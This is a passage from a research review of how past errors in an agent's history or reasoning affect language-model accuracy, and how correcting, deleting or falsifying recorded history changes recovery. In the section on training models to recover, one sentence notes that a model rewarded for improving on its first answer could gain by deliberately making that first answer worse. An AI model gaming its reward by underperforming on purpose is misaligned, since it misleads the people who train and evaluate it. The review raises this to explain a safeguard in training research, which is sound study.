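The task may be too easy to reveal any remaining sensitivity to planted errors, since it requires only one addition per turn. A separate test measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single reply with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 with thinking managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. When each turn contained ten words instead of one, accuracy fell even with written reasoning, and larger models lasted longer. Planting errors in a task that difficult would be a more demanding test.

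### Reward training or a cleaner context?

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the thinking models resisted the effect. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at a task, which may weaken its tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. The second is that the software around Qwen3 removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each new turn afresh, with less old text to influence it.

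The researchers found that the models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. This presumably means answers before the last one, since a model needs the last total to update it. If the models had added up all the words again, their scores should have fallen sharply when the history was wrong, because turn accuracy is judged from the recorded total.

The experiments so far can't separate the two explanations, because the thinking models differed from the ordinary ones in both respects.

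| Model | Old reasoning removed | Old reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking model (Qwen3) | Accuracy stays level as errors increase | Not tested |
| Ordinary model told to reason (Gemma3) | The model stops reasoning | Accuracy falls as errors increase |

The missing test would give a thinking model a history that includes its old reasoning, with each wrong answer following from a matching mistake in that reasoning. If accuracy fell as errors increased but stayed level once the reasoning was removed, the removal would be the better explanation. If accuracy stayed level either way, training would be the better explanation. The test also needs a fully correct history with the reasoning kept, because old reasoning makes the context much longer. To complete the comparison, the software could start each of Gemma3's replies with the opening words of a reasoning passage, so that the model reasons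 even without earlier examples.

Training probably did not make Qwen3-8B resistant to its past errors in general. The model uses the same network with or without reasoning, and Qwen3 models self-condition when reasoning is off. If training matters, it must work through the reasoning that the model writes.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) is the closest test of the two explanations. Its agent has to move unlocked log files into an archive without touching locked ones. Occasional messages tell the agent that a file's lock has changed, but not whether the file is now locked. The agent has to work this out from the history, which always contains every command and message. Mouseli and Moayedi varied whether the agent reasoned before each command and whether its earlier reasoning stayed in the context.

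When Qwen3-8B did not reason, 22.8 percent of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule about locks. When it reasoned at each step, the figure fell to between 1.4 and 2.3 percent, whether its old reasoning was kept or removed. In episodes twice as long, keeping the old reasoning reduced violations from 4.6 to 1.7 percent. Fresh reasoning at each step therefore mattered most in this task, and its benefit did not depend on removing the old reasoning.

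The old reasoning in those runs was mostly sound, however, while the running-sum test concerns histories full of mistakes. Mouseli and Moayedi tested a situation closer to that one. They selected 75 cases in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then announced a change that locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 10 cases when the researchers removed its notes and in 31 when they kept them. With fresh reasoning and the notes kept, it did so in 21. Reasoning made the agent respond more to the new event, but the agent still often acted on the outdated note or miscounted the changes. Numbering the announcements cut these errors from 26 to 13 in a repeat of the test.

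Reinforcement learning can also improve recovery directly. In a test described in *Steepest Paths First* (2026), researchers changed one digit in the last step of a partial solution and let the model continue. Before reinforcement learning, the model recovered without explicitly saying that it was rewriting anything in 7.8 percent of 193 cases. After 100 training steps, it did so in 40.1 to 46.1 percent, still less than half. The error was in the model's current reasoning, so the improvement can't have come from removing old reasoning.

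### What agents keep between tool calls

In the running-sum task, each turn begins with a new user message, and the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns. A coding agent may instead make a hundred tool calls in response to one request. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) report in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* that providers keep the reasoning from the current series of tool calls and reject requests that omit it, but differ in how they treat reasoning from before the user's latest message.

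| Provider | Reasoning from before the user's latest message |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Recommends carrying it forward, in encrypted form |
| Anthropic | Removes it on the company's servers |
| Google (Gemini) | Does not check for it, but warns that results may be worse without it |
| DeepSeek | Ignores it and advises developers to leave it out |

An agent that works for hours on a single request keeps much of its old reasoning, at least until the harness shortens the history. If Qwen3 resisted errors only because its old reasoning was gone, this agent would lack that protection.

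Deleting the old reasoning is a risky remedy. Li and colleagues tested eight open models on tool-use tasks that ran for two to eight user turns. When they deleted all reasoning from earlier turns but kept the actions and results, one model's success rate fell by 51.3 percentage points, while another's rose by 3.9. Size did not explain the difference, since the effects on three models with 32 billion parameters differed by up to 51.5 points. Some models made up for the missing reasoning with extra work, and others got stuck in loops. Old reasoning can contain errors, but it also records plans and intermediate results that the agent may need.

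Coding agents seem to depend less on their old reasoning. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) reports that two agents mostly solved about as many tasks when researchers deleted it. In 7 of the 14 tests where deletion was immediate, runs became significantly longer, though usually by less than 20 percent. A coding agent can often recover what it needs by reading the files again, which may explain why deletion did little harm.

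### When the error is in the current reasoning

Sinha and colleagues planted errors in past answers, outside the reasoning that the model was writing. Thinking models did much worse in several studies that placed a bad passage inside that reasoning.

*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) tests how a poor opening affects the rest of an answer. The researchers had three reasoning models answer problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, 32 times each. For each model, they chose ten failed answers to problems that it sometimes solved. They kept the first 15 percent of each answer and had the model continue from there 16 times. Accuracy was nearly 20 percentage points lower than when the model started from scratch.

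The first 15 percent of a failed answer may contain no mistake, only an unpromising approach, so the result is as relevant to plan anchoring as to self-conditioning. Either way, the models often failed to abandon a start that they could have avoided. They did better when they ran several attempts in parallel and shared short summaries between them, which reduced the loss from 19.9 to 7.8 points for a model with 14 billion parameters.

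A similar test on newer problems suggests that the damage can happen at a single point. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cut failed solutions by Qwen3-4B, with thinking on, at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each. In the examples shown, the model usually succeeded from the early cuts, but its success rate then dropped sharply and stayed low. Much of the reasoning before the drop may therefore be worth keeping, if someone can find where the drop occurs.

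A model can recognize bad reasoning and still fail to escape it. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) planted one of four kinds of text at the start of a model's reasoning: empty rambling, a solution to an unrelated question, a solution to a slightly altered version of the question, or a wrong solution to the right question. In a separate test, they asked the models whether such text was helpful.

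Models from 7 to 70 billion parameters were good at identifying rambling and irrelevant text, and larger ones were better. But all four kinds of text lowered accuracy when they appeared in the model's own reasoning, by as much as 92 percent of its original level. When the reasoning included a short irrelevant passage, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. The larger models were more likely to continue an existing line of reasoning, which fits Sinha and colleagues' idea that better use of context has a drawback.

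Yang and colleagues read 30 cases in which the largest model failed after a short irrelevant passage. In 28, the model continued with the wrong subject. In 29, it paused at least once to reconsider, but only checked details of the irrelevant problem. So phrases such as "wait" in a model's reasoning are weak evidence that it is reconsidering its whole approach.

An instruction to look for mistakes made almost no difference. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the planted text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points for wrong solutions and for full solutions to the altered question, but the models still reached at most about half of their normal accuracy in these cases. Many of the planted solutions already ended in an answer, which made the model less likely to continue and probably made this test harder than recovering from an error halfway through a solution.

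Most of these models had learned to reason by imitating another model's output, so their failures might be weak evidence about reinforcement learning. But the EXAONE Deep models, which were trained with reinforcement learning, also showed no benefit from size when the irrelevant passage was short. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will abandon a bad line of thought.

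This does not make thinking models worse than ordinary ones overall. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on some tests that reward step-by-step work. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reading, the ordinary models recovered more often and scored 58.4 percent, against 54.1 percent for the thinking models. On two other tests, the thinking models did better mainly because they made fewer errors in the first place.

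A long history may also make models check their work less. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that extra text in the context made models write shorter reasoning and begin fewer checks of their own work. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" recovered some of the lost accuracy, but it worked better without the extra text. A thinking model may therefore be worse at correcting itself late in an agent run than on a short problem.

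### Tests on newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the planted-error running-sum test on a thinking model released in 2026. The closest follow-up, Serval's test of a planted counter error, used Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off.

Nam and colleagues found some evidence that a model with thinking can still be affected by its past answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was released in 2026, were among the commercial models that did worse on problems about shapes after planted mistakes. Gemini could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before each answer. However, the models could repeat an earlier answer in the shape problems, which the running sum does not allow, so resistance to past errors in one kind of task may not carry over to the other.

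In a more favorable example, *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model working through MD5, a standard algorithm for computing a file's digital fingerprint, in 196 tool calls that each depend on earlier ones. The paper presents this as evidence that errors need not build up over long tasks. The researchers made the arithmetic reliable by checking basic operations against repeated answers. A well-designed system can therefore prevent many errors, but a run with few errors is little evidence of how the model would respond to them.

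*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative study for current agent work. It had agents do benchmark tasks one after another in a single session, although agents normally start each task with an empty history. One set involved up to 20 tasks with a simulated phone's email, calendar and contacts. The other involved up to 40 software problems from the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. The wording and scoring of each task stayed the same.

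With the history included, Claude Opus 4.6 scored on average within 1.7 points of its result on isolated tasks and GPT-5.4 within 0.3, but DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points. The models had scored about equally well on isolated software problems, so ordinary benchmarks would not have predicted this difference. The history can also make a model less consistent while barely changing its average. GPT-5.4's average on the software problems fell by only 0.2 points, but the share of problems it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points.

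Some of the damage came from earlier work that looked successful. In one session, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped after 130. It then reused the script in later tasks without checking whether there were more contacts. Across the three models, runs using scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2 percent of the time, compared with 86.7 percent for runs using scripts that checked whether they had retrieved everything. This is only a correlation, but it shows how an unchecked assumption can cause later errors.

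All three models did worse when Froger and colleagues let the software sessions keep up to 900,000 tokens of history than with a context window of 200,000 tokens. DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 15.1 points. The length of the history, past errors and outdated beliefs could all have contributed, and the study does not separate their effects.

### Training models to recover

Ordinary reward training gives a model little practice with flawed histories if every task starts from a clean one. One early remedy was to train models to correct their own answers. In a method proposed by Kumar and colleagues in 2024, as Nam and colleagues describe it, the model answers a question twice and earns a reward for improving on its first answer. The training also keeps the first answer close to what the original model would have written. Otherwise, the model could earn a larger reward by making its first answer worse.

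Nam and colleagues tested a different approach on small models, training them with planted mistakes and rewarding them for answering correctly despite those mistakes. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, after three earlier wrong turns.

| Model and type of question | Before training | Ordinary reward training | Reward training with planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, logic and knowledge | 22.2 | 28.8 | 46.4 |
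| Qwen3-4B, logic and knowledge | 58.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, social reasoning | 45.8 | 47.3 | 65.2 |

Rewarding correct answers did little alone, which suggests that not all reward training makes a model ignore its past errors. Thinking models are trained for much longer, which could have a stronger effect. Training with planted errors helped a great deal in two of these three cases.

A model's own mistakes should provide more realistic practice at recovering from errors. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) proposes starting reinforcement learning partway through the model's failed solutions and rewarding the model for reaching the right answer from there. The paper reports that this training improves recovery from misleading early reasoning.

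For agents, *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes a method that also uses demonstrations. It has four steps:

1. The model in training, called the student, starts a software task and makes its own choices, including mistakes.
2. Partway through, a stronger model takes over from the situation the student has created.
3. The researchers use the task's own tests to select successful runs.
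4. The student learns to imitate the selected work.

The method adapts an idea from Ross and colleagues' work on imitation learning. In the driving example, the expert takes the wheel at the edge of the road and shows the student how to get back to the middle. Combining expert demonstrations with the student's own runs worked better in the paper's experiments than using demonstrations alone.

Froger and colleagues extended training to whole sessions. They had Muse Glimmer-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, work through phone tasks until its history exceeded about 100,000 tokens. It succeeded on only about a quarter of these tasks, so the history contained many real failures. They then saved the session, including the state of the simulated phone. During training, the model continued from the saved session eight separate times, doing six more tasks each time without a reset.

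The reward for a task depended partly on what happened afterward. If rᵢ is the score on task i, the reward was

Rᵢ = 0.85 · rᵢ + 0.15 · (average score on the later tasks),

except for the last task, whose reward was just its own score. An agent that completed a task but left behind a faulty script could therefore lose some of its reward when later tasks failed.

Before training, the model's average score was 0.54 on isolated tasks but 0.23 on the same tasks in sessions with a long history. Training on isolated tasks raised the isolated score by only 3 percent, while training in the sessions raised the session score by 91 percent. The researchers then tested the models on SWE-Bench Pro, although this training had included no software tasks.

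| Training | Isolated problems solved | Solved in one long session | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 45.8% | 25.6% | −20.2 |
| Isolated tasks | 46.3% | 24.4% | −21.9 |
| One task after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% | −6.3 |
| Six tasks in a row from a fresh start | 47.6% | 36.9% | −10.7 |
| Six tasks in a row after a long history | 48.0% | 42.0% | −6.0 |

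Most of the improvement in accuracy came from training the agent on a single task after a long history. Training it on several tasks in a row added little accuracy, but the agent used 21 to 41 percent fewer output tokens across the tests than with single-task training. Including later tasks in the reward made only a small difference.

The fully trained agent also ran tests more often, spending an average of 2.7 turns per software problem on them, compared with about 1.1 each for the original model and the one trained on isolated tasks. This may have helped it catch errors it would otherwise have carried into later work.

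The results come from a single model. Its training combined practice with failures, long contexts and summarized histories, so the results don't show that it became less sensitive to its own errors in particular. Researchers could test this by giving the model equally long histories with different shares of failed tasks, before and after training, and checking whether training narrowed the gap in accuracy between histories with few failures and those with many.

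## What changing the recorded history shows about the cause

If past errors in the context make new ones more likely, removing them should lower the error rate. Researchers can test this by editing the history and keeping everything else the same. This is difficult with an agent, because its mistakes may also have changed files or databases, and editing the context doesn't undo those changes.

### Showing the model less of its past

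Sinha and colleagues ran Gemma3 12B on their running-sum task with a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the context. The smaller the window, the longer the model executed the task correctly.

A fixed window suits the running sum because the model needs only the latest total from its past. Sinha and colleagues accept that such a window works only for tasks that don't depend on distant events.

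The window test and the planted-history test make up for each other's main weakness. A window removes errors the model itself made, but it also shortens the context, which could help by itself. The planted histories rule out that explanation, but their errors are artificial.

The task is also convenient because the running total exists only in the conversation. When an experimenter replaces a wrong total with the right one, no database or file still holds the wrong number.

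### Saving an agent partway through a run

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can establish the cause of a failure just by reading a finished run. They want researchers to save an agent's exact state partway through a run, change one thing in its history, and let it continue with and without the change.

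A researcher can repair an error in the recorded history, attribute the same words to a different speaker, substitute harmless text of the same length, or insert an error that never occurred. Sinha and colleagues repaired and inserted errors in their planted histories. Other experiments changed the speaker by relabeling a model's false claim as a user's message. None of these experiments included an environment outside the conversation.

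Restoring a saved state is easy to get wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task whose tools sometimes fail at random, then continued each one with a fixed script instead of a model. The restored runs differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20 percent of the time. They differed because the saved files left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. Restored copies all matched each other, so comparing only the copies would have missed the fault. When the researchers saved that position too, every restored run matched the original.

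### A corrected record over an uncorrected world

Pakhomov and colleagues used frozen states to separate an agent's record of what happened from the actual state of the world. The record includes receipts, which are the replies from the agent's tools. Each frozen state saves one record together with one world, and the researchers can restore the pair as often as they like.

Their first experiment uses AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, and uses tools to work out what belongs in each slot. The researchers took 319 states from about two-thirds of the way through a run, when the agent had already entered a wrong value. Two other models, gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5, then continued for up to 24 steps from four versions of the history. The grid still held the wrong value in all four.

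Recovery is the share of the next two or three unfinished slots that held the right value at the end. A slot with a wrong value counts as unfinished, and in 272 of the 319 states the scored slots included the agent's mistake.

| Version of the history | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Original, with the wrong entry visible (O) | 50.1% |
| Original plus a neutral note (N) | 50.6% |
| Original plus a truthful note that gives the correct value (T) | 65.8% |
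| Correct value written as the agent's own completed action (F) | 43.7% |

The truthful note identified the wrong entry, gave the right value and warned that the grid still held the wrong one. The neutral note was just as long but contained no information about the task. In the last version, the researchers rewrote the agent's call and its receipt so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value originally.

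The main measure compares each edit with its own control:

D = (T − N) − (F − O) = 15.2 − (−6.4) = 21.6 points,

with a 95 percent interval from 18.2 to 25.1. The difference had the same direction in both models.

The last row shows a loss, whereas simple copying would predict a gain. The history there contains a call with the correct value that appears to be the agent's own, and copying that call would fix the grid. Copying could still explain much of the benefit of the truthful note, because 11.6 of its 15.2 points came from the slot named in the note, where the agent only had to use the value it was reading.

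The agent's trust in the record explains the loss better, since an agent that believes a slot is finished has no reason to return to it. But this explains only part of the loss, because the falsified slot accounts for 2.3 of the 6.4 points. Pakhomov and colleagues have no mechanism for the remaining 4.1 points, which were lost on other slots.

They also tested which part of the note helped. In a new set of runs from the same states, a note with only the correct value raised recovery by 11.7 points over the original history, compared with 16.5 for the full note. A note that pointed out the wrong entry without correcting it had no clear effect. Giving the agents the correct value apparently helped more than showing them where the mistake was.

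In another set of runs, the researchers corrected the grid itself in half of the conditions. Removing the error from the history brought no measurable benefit, even when the grid was correct, which is when a clean history should help most. When the error remained in the grid, rewriting the history lowered recovery by 5.5 points. With the grid corrected, the rewritten history was accurate, but recovery was still 1.6 points lower than with the original history, a difference that could be due to chance.

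However, this is only a weak test of self-conditioning. The edit removed one mistake from a history that ran to 391 messages in a sample state, while Sinha and colleagues changed up to all of a model's past answers. A small effect of one old error could easily go undetected.

A larger problem is that the note and the false action differed in more than whether they were true. The note came in a user's message, left the error visible and said that work remained, while the false action appeared as the agent's own work, hid the error and implied that the work was done. Models often catch an error more readily when a user seems to have made it, which alone would favor the note. Pakhomov and colleagues say that testing a false note and a truthful edit to the agent's own action would separate the effect of truth from the effects of these other differences.

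Agents reached the 24-step limit in 71 percent of runs, but this matters less than it might seem because D was already 26 points after six steps, when nearly all runs were still going. Both models were continuing another model's work, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent responds to a history it produced itself.

### A database write that the record gets wrong

The earlier example of the 60 customer records shows why a false record can do damage. Suppose the agent inserts record 31. The database usually returns an accurate receipt, but it can also report success and then cancel the change, or complete the change and lose the receipt. If the agent trusts the receipt without checking, and the database accepts duplicates, there are four possible results.

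| Receipt | Record 31 in the database | What the agent does next | Records at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Present | Moves on to record 32 | 60 |
| Failure | Absent | Inserts record 31 again | 60 |
| Success | Absent | Moves on to record 32 | 59 |
| Failure | Present | Inserts record 31 again | 61, with one duplicate |

If a harness changed "failure" to "success" in the history, the second case would become the third. The history would show no errors, but the database would be missing a customer. An agent that looked up record 31 before acting would end with 60 records in every case, though it would need one extra call.

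Pakhomov and colleagues created these four combinations in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate everyday applications by writing code. They let an agent work until its first successful change to the application data, then paused the run. They either kept the success message or replaced it with a failure message, and independently set the database to its state before or after the change. For each of 65 tasks, the two models each continued twice from every combination, for 1,040 runs in total. The table shows how often they completed the whole task.

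| | Change absent from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt reports success | 28.5% | 48.8% |
| Receipt reports failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

A success receipt lowered the completion rate by 17 points when the change was absent and raised it by 10 points when the change was present. The difference between these two effects is 27 points, with a 97.5 percent interval from 14 to 42.

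The two accurate histories led to similar completion rates, 45.4 and 48.8 percent, even though one contained a failure, so an accurately recorded failure did little harm. The completion rate was lowest when the history falsely showed success.

The agents' later actions partly match the example. On the 40 tasks where the original change had added a database row, claude-sonnet-5 added a duplicate row in 51 percent of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4 percent after a true success receipt. For gpt-5.5 the figures were 19 and 11 percent, too close to show a clear effect.

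Neither model relied on the receipt alone. After a receipt reporting success, the agents repeated the request in 53 percent of runs where the change was missing, but in only 10 percent of runs where it was present. Presumably they often saw signs in the application of whether the change had happened.

These repeats are also hard to explain by copying. The original request was visible in all four conditions, so copying alone should have produced about the same number of repeats in each. But claude-sonnet-5 repeated the request in 5 to 91 percent of runs, depending on the receipt and the database. The state of the database also affected how often gpt-5.5 repeated it, though the receipt had no clear effect. Copying may add some repeats in every condition, but that would not explain the differences between conditions. By contrast, Gumaan's much smaller models became more likely to repeat a call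 even after a false report of success.

The researchers ran the same test on six more models, bringing the total to eight from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In all eight, the estimated effect of a success receipt was more favorable when the change was present. The result was statistically clear in six models at the stricter 97.5 percent level and in seven at 95 percent. The exception at 95 percent was gpt-4o-mini, which sent the request again in more than half of its runs whatever the receipt and the database showed. The researchers added gpt-4o only after that unclear result. Without it, the result was clear in five of seven models at 97.5 percent and six of seven at 95 percent.

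The two receipts differed in wording as well as in truth. The failure message included the explicit statement "no application data was changed", while the success receipt was the application's ordinary confirmation. That statement may explain some of the effect, including the duplicate rows. The mismatches were also artificial. In the researchers' ordinary AppWorld runs, all 72 changes reported as successful had taken effect, so the experiment shows the effect of a false receipt but doesn't measure how often false receipts occur.

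### Which additions and deletions help

A correct hint might help because of what it says, or only because any new message prompts the agent to look again. In *REFLECT*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed failed runs after adding a message about the suspected error. Pakhomov and colleagues report that the agents corrected 78.7 percent of cases with a correct hint, 46.3 percent with a placebo and 35.6 percent with no hint.

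By those figures, about three-quarters of the improvement came from the content of the hint and the rest from receiving any message at all. This split is approximate. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that the placebo runs used slightly more random sampling than the main replays, and that Lin and colleagues did not report how closely their replays reproduced the original runs.

The effect of a neutral note seems to vary. On AgentCE-Bench, the note changed recovery by less than half a point. In a separate AppWorld test, a similar note raised claude-sonnet-5's score by 6.7 points. An experiment that adds a correction without a matching placebo could therefore overstate the correction's effect.

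Deleting false text helps when the text itself is misleading the agent. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) covers tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking agents to software. In the study, a language model removed the suggested next step from each error message. Removing misleading terminal commands raised the rate at which agents recovered from the failure by 37.5 percentage points, while removing correct suggestions made almost no difference.

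Deleting earlier errors from the history helped far less when they came from the agent's own judgment. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) tested agents that had to report their task's status with a label. In every system tested, removing an earlier wrong label led to a correct report in at most 0.6 percent of cases. If the agents had only been copying the old label, removing it should have helped much more. Whatever led to the first wrong report was probably still there, as it was when Gumaan's harness deleted a failed call and the agent made the same call again.

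### Telling a model to disregard its history

An instruction to ignore part of the history leaves the text in place. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested whether that is enough. A simulated user argues more and more insistently for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then withdraws the claim or asks the model to start afresh. If w is the wrong answer, the remaining influence is

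Δ = p(w) after the reset − p(w) in a clean conversation,

where p(w) is the probability that the model gives to w. Shnaidman tested seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of 500 questions, which makes 14 pairs of model and test. A pair counted as restored only if its accuracy and answer probabilities returned almost to their clean levels.

| Treatment after the false claims | Pairs restored, out of 14 |
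|---|---|
| The user asks the model to ignore them | 2 |
| The user admits that they were wrong | 2 |
| A system message warns about them | 2 |
| The model verifies its answer | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
| A reconstruction of the task's facts replaces it | 12 |
| The software deletes all of the false claims | 14 |

The result in the last row is nearly true by definition, because deleting the whole argument leaves almost the same context as a clean conversation. Partial deletion is more informative. In five pairs with a large remaining influence, Δ averaged 0.46 with the full history, 0.41 without the most insistent message and 0.28 without the two most insistent. It reached zero only when all of the false claims were removed. Neutral conversations of similar length had no such effect, so length doesn't explain the result.

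The models could also recover with the false claims still in view. Average accuracy was 36.8 percent after an ordinary reset and 92.9 percent when Shnaidman kept the full history and added trusted evidence. That evidence came from the tests' own reference answers, so it largely gave the solution away, but the result still shows that the models could reach the right answer despite the old text. The truthful note on AgentCE-Bench and the reminders that corrected Serval's counter similarly supplied a reliable value without removing the mistake.

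The study is less direct evidence about self-conditioning, because the preserved history contains both the user's claims and the model's replies to them. Shnaidman notes that the experiment can't separate deference to the user from consistency with the model's own earlier answers. As in the running sum, deletion was safe here because the false answer existed only in the conversation.

### A fresh conversation over old files

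Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, tested what happens when a coding agent loses its conversation but keeps its work. They chose four problems from SymPy, a mathematics library, on which the model GPT-5.6 Luna often ended its runs by sending three invalid tool requests in a row. In half of the 40 runs, the harness responded to the third invalid request by leaving the files as they were and starting a new conversation with the original problem and a short summary of which files had changed. Both groups had at most 60 model calls per run.

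| Outcome | Ordinary runs | Runs with a fresh conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Ended after repeated invalid requests | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Ended at the call limit | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Average cost | $0.038 | $0.059 |

The agents still failed, but in a different way, and the runs cost 57 percent more. The design explains part of the change, because the harness restarted the conversation exactly where an ordinary run would have ended. Still, the agents solved nothing with the many additional calls they had after the restart.

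The failure of these runs is only weak evidence that the old conversation was not the sole obstacle. The problems were very hard for this model, which had succeeded only once in 40 earlier attempts at them, so even an effective treatment might have produced few successes. With 20 runs in each group, the data are also compatible with a benefit of up to about 15 percentage points. The agents may have lacked the ability to solve the problems, or their earlier edits may have made the problems harder to solve. Jain and Vedam can't separate these explanations because they did not restore the original files.

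In the ChainSWE benchmark, coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that agents fixed 58.9 percent of bugs when they started each one from a correctly repaired version of the code, but 36.5 percent when they inherited the results of earlier work. The researchers attribute 48 percent of the later failures to that inherited code, which would remain even if the conversation were cleared between bugs.
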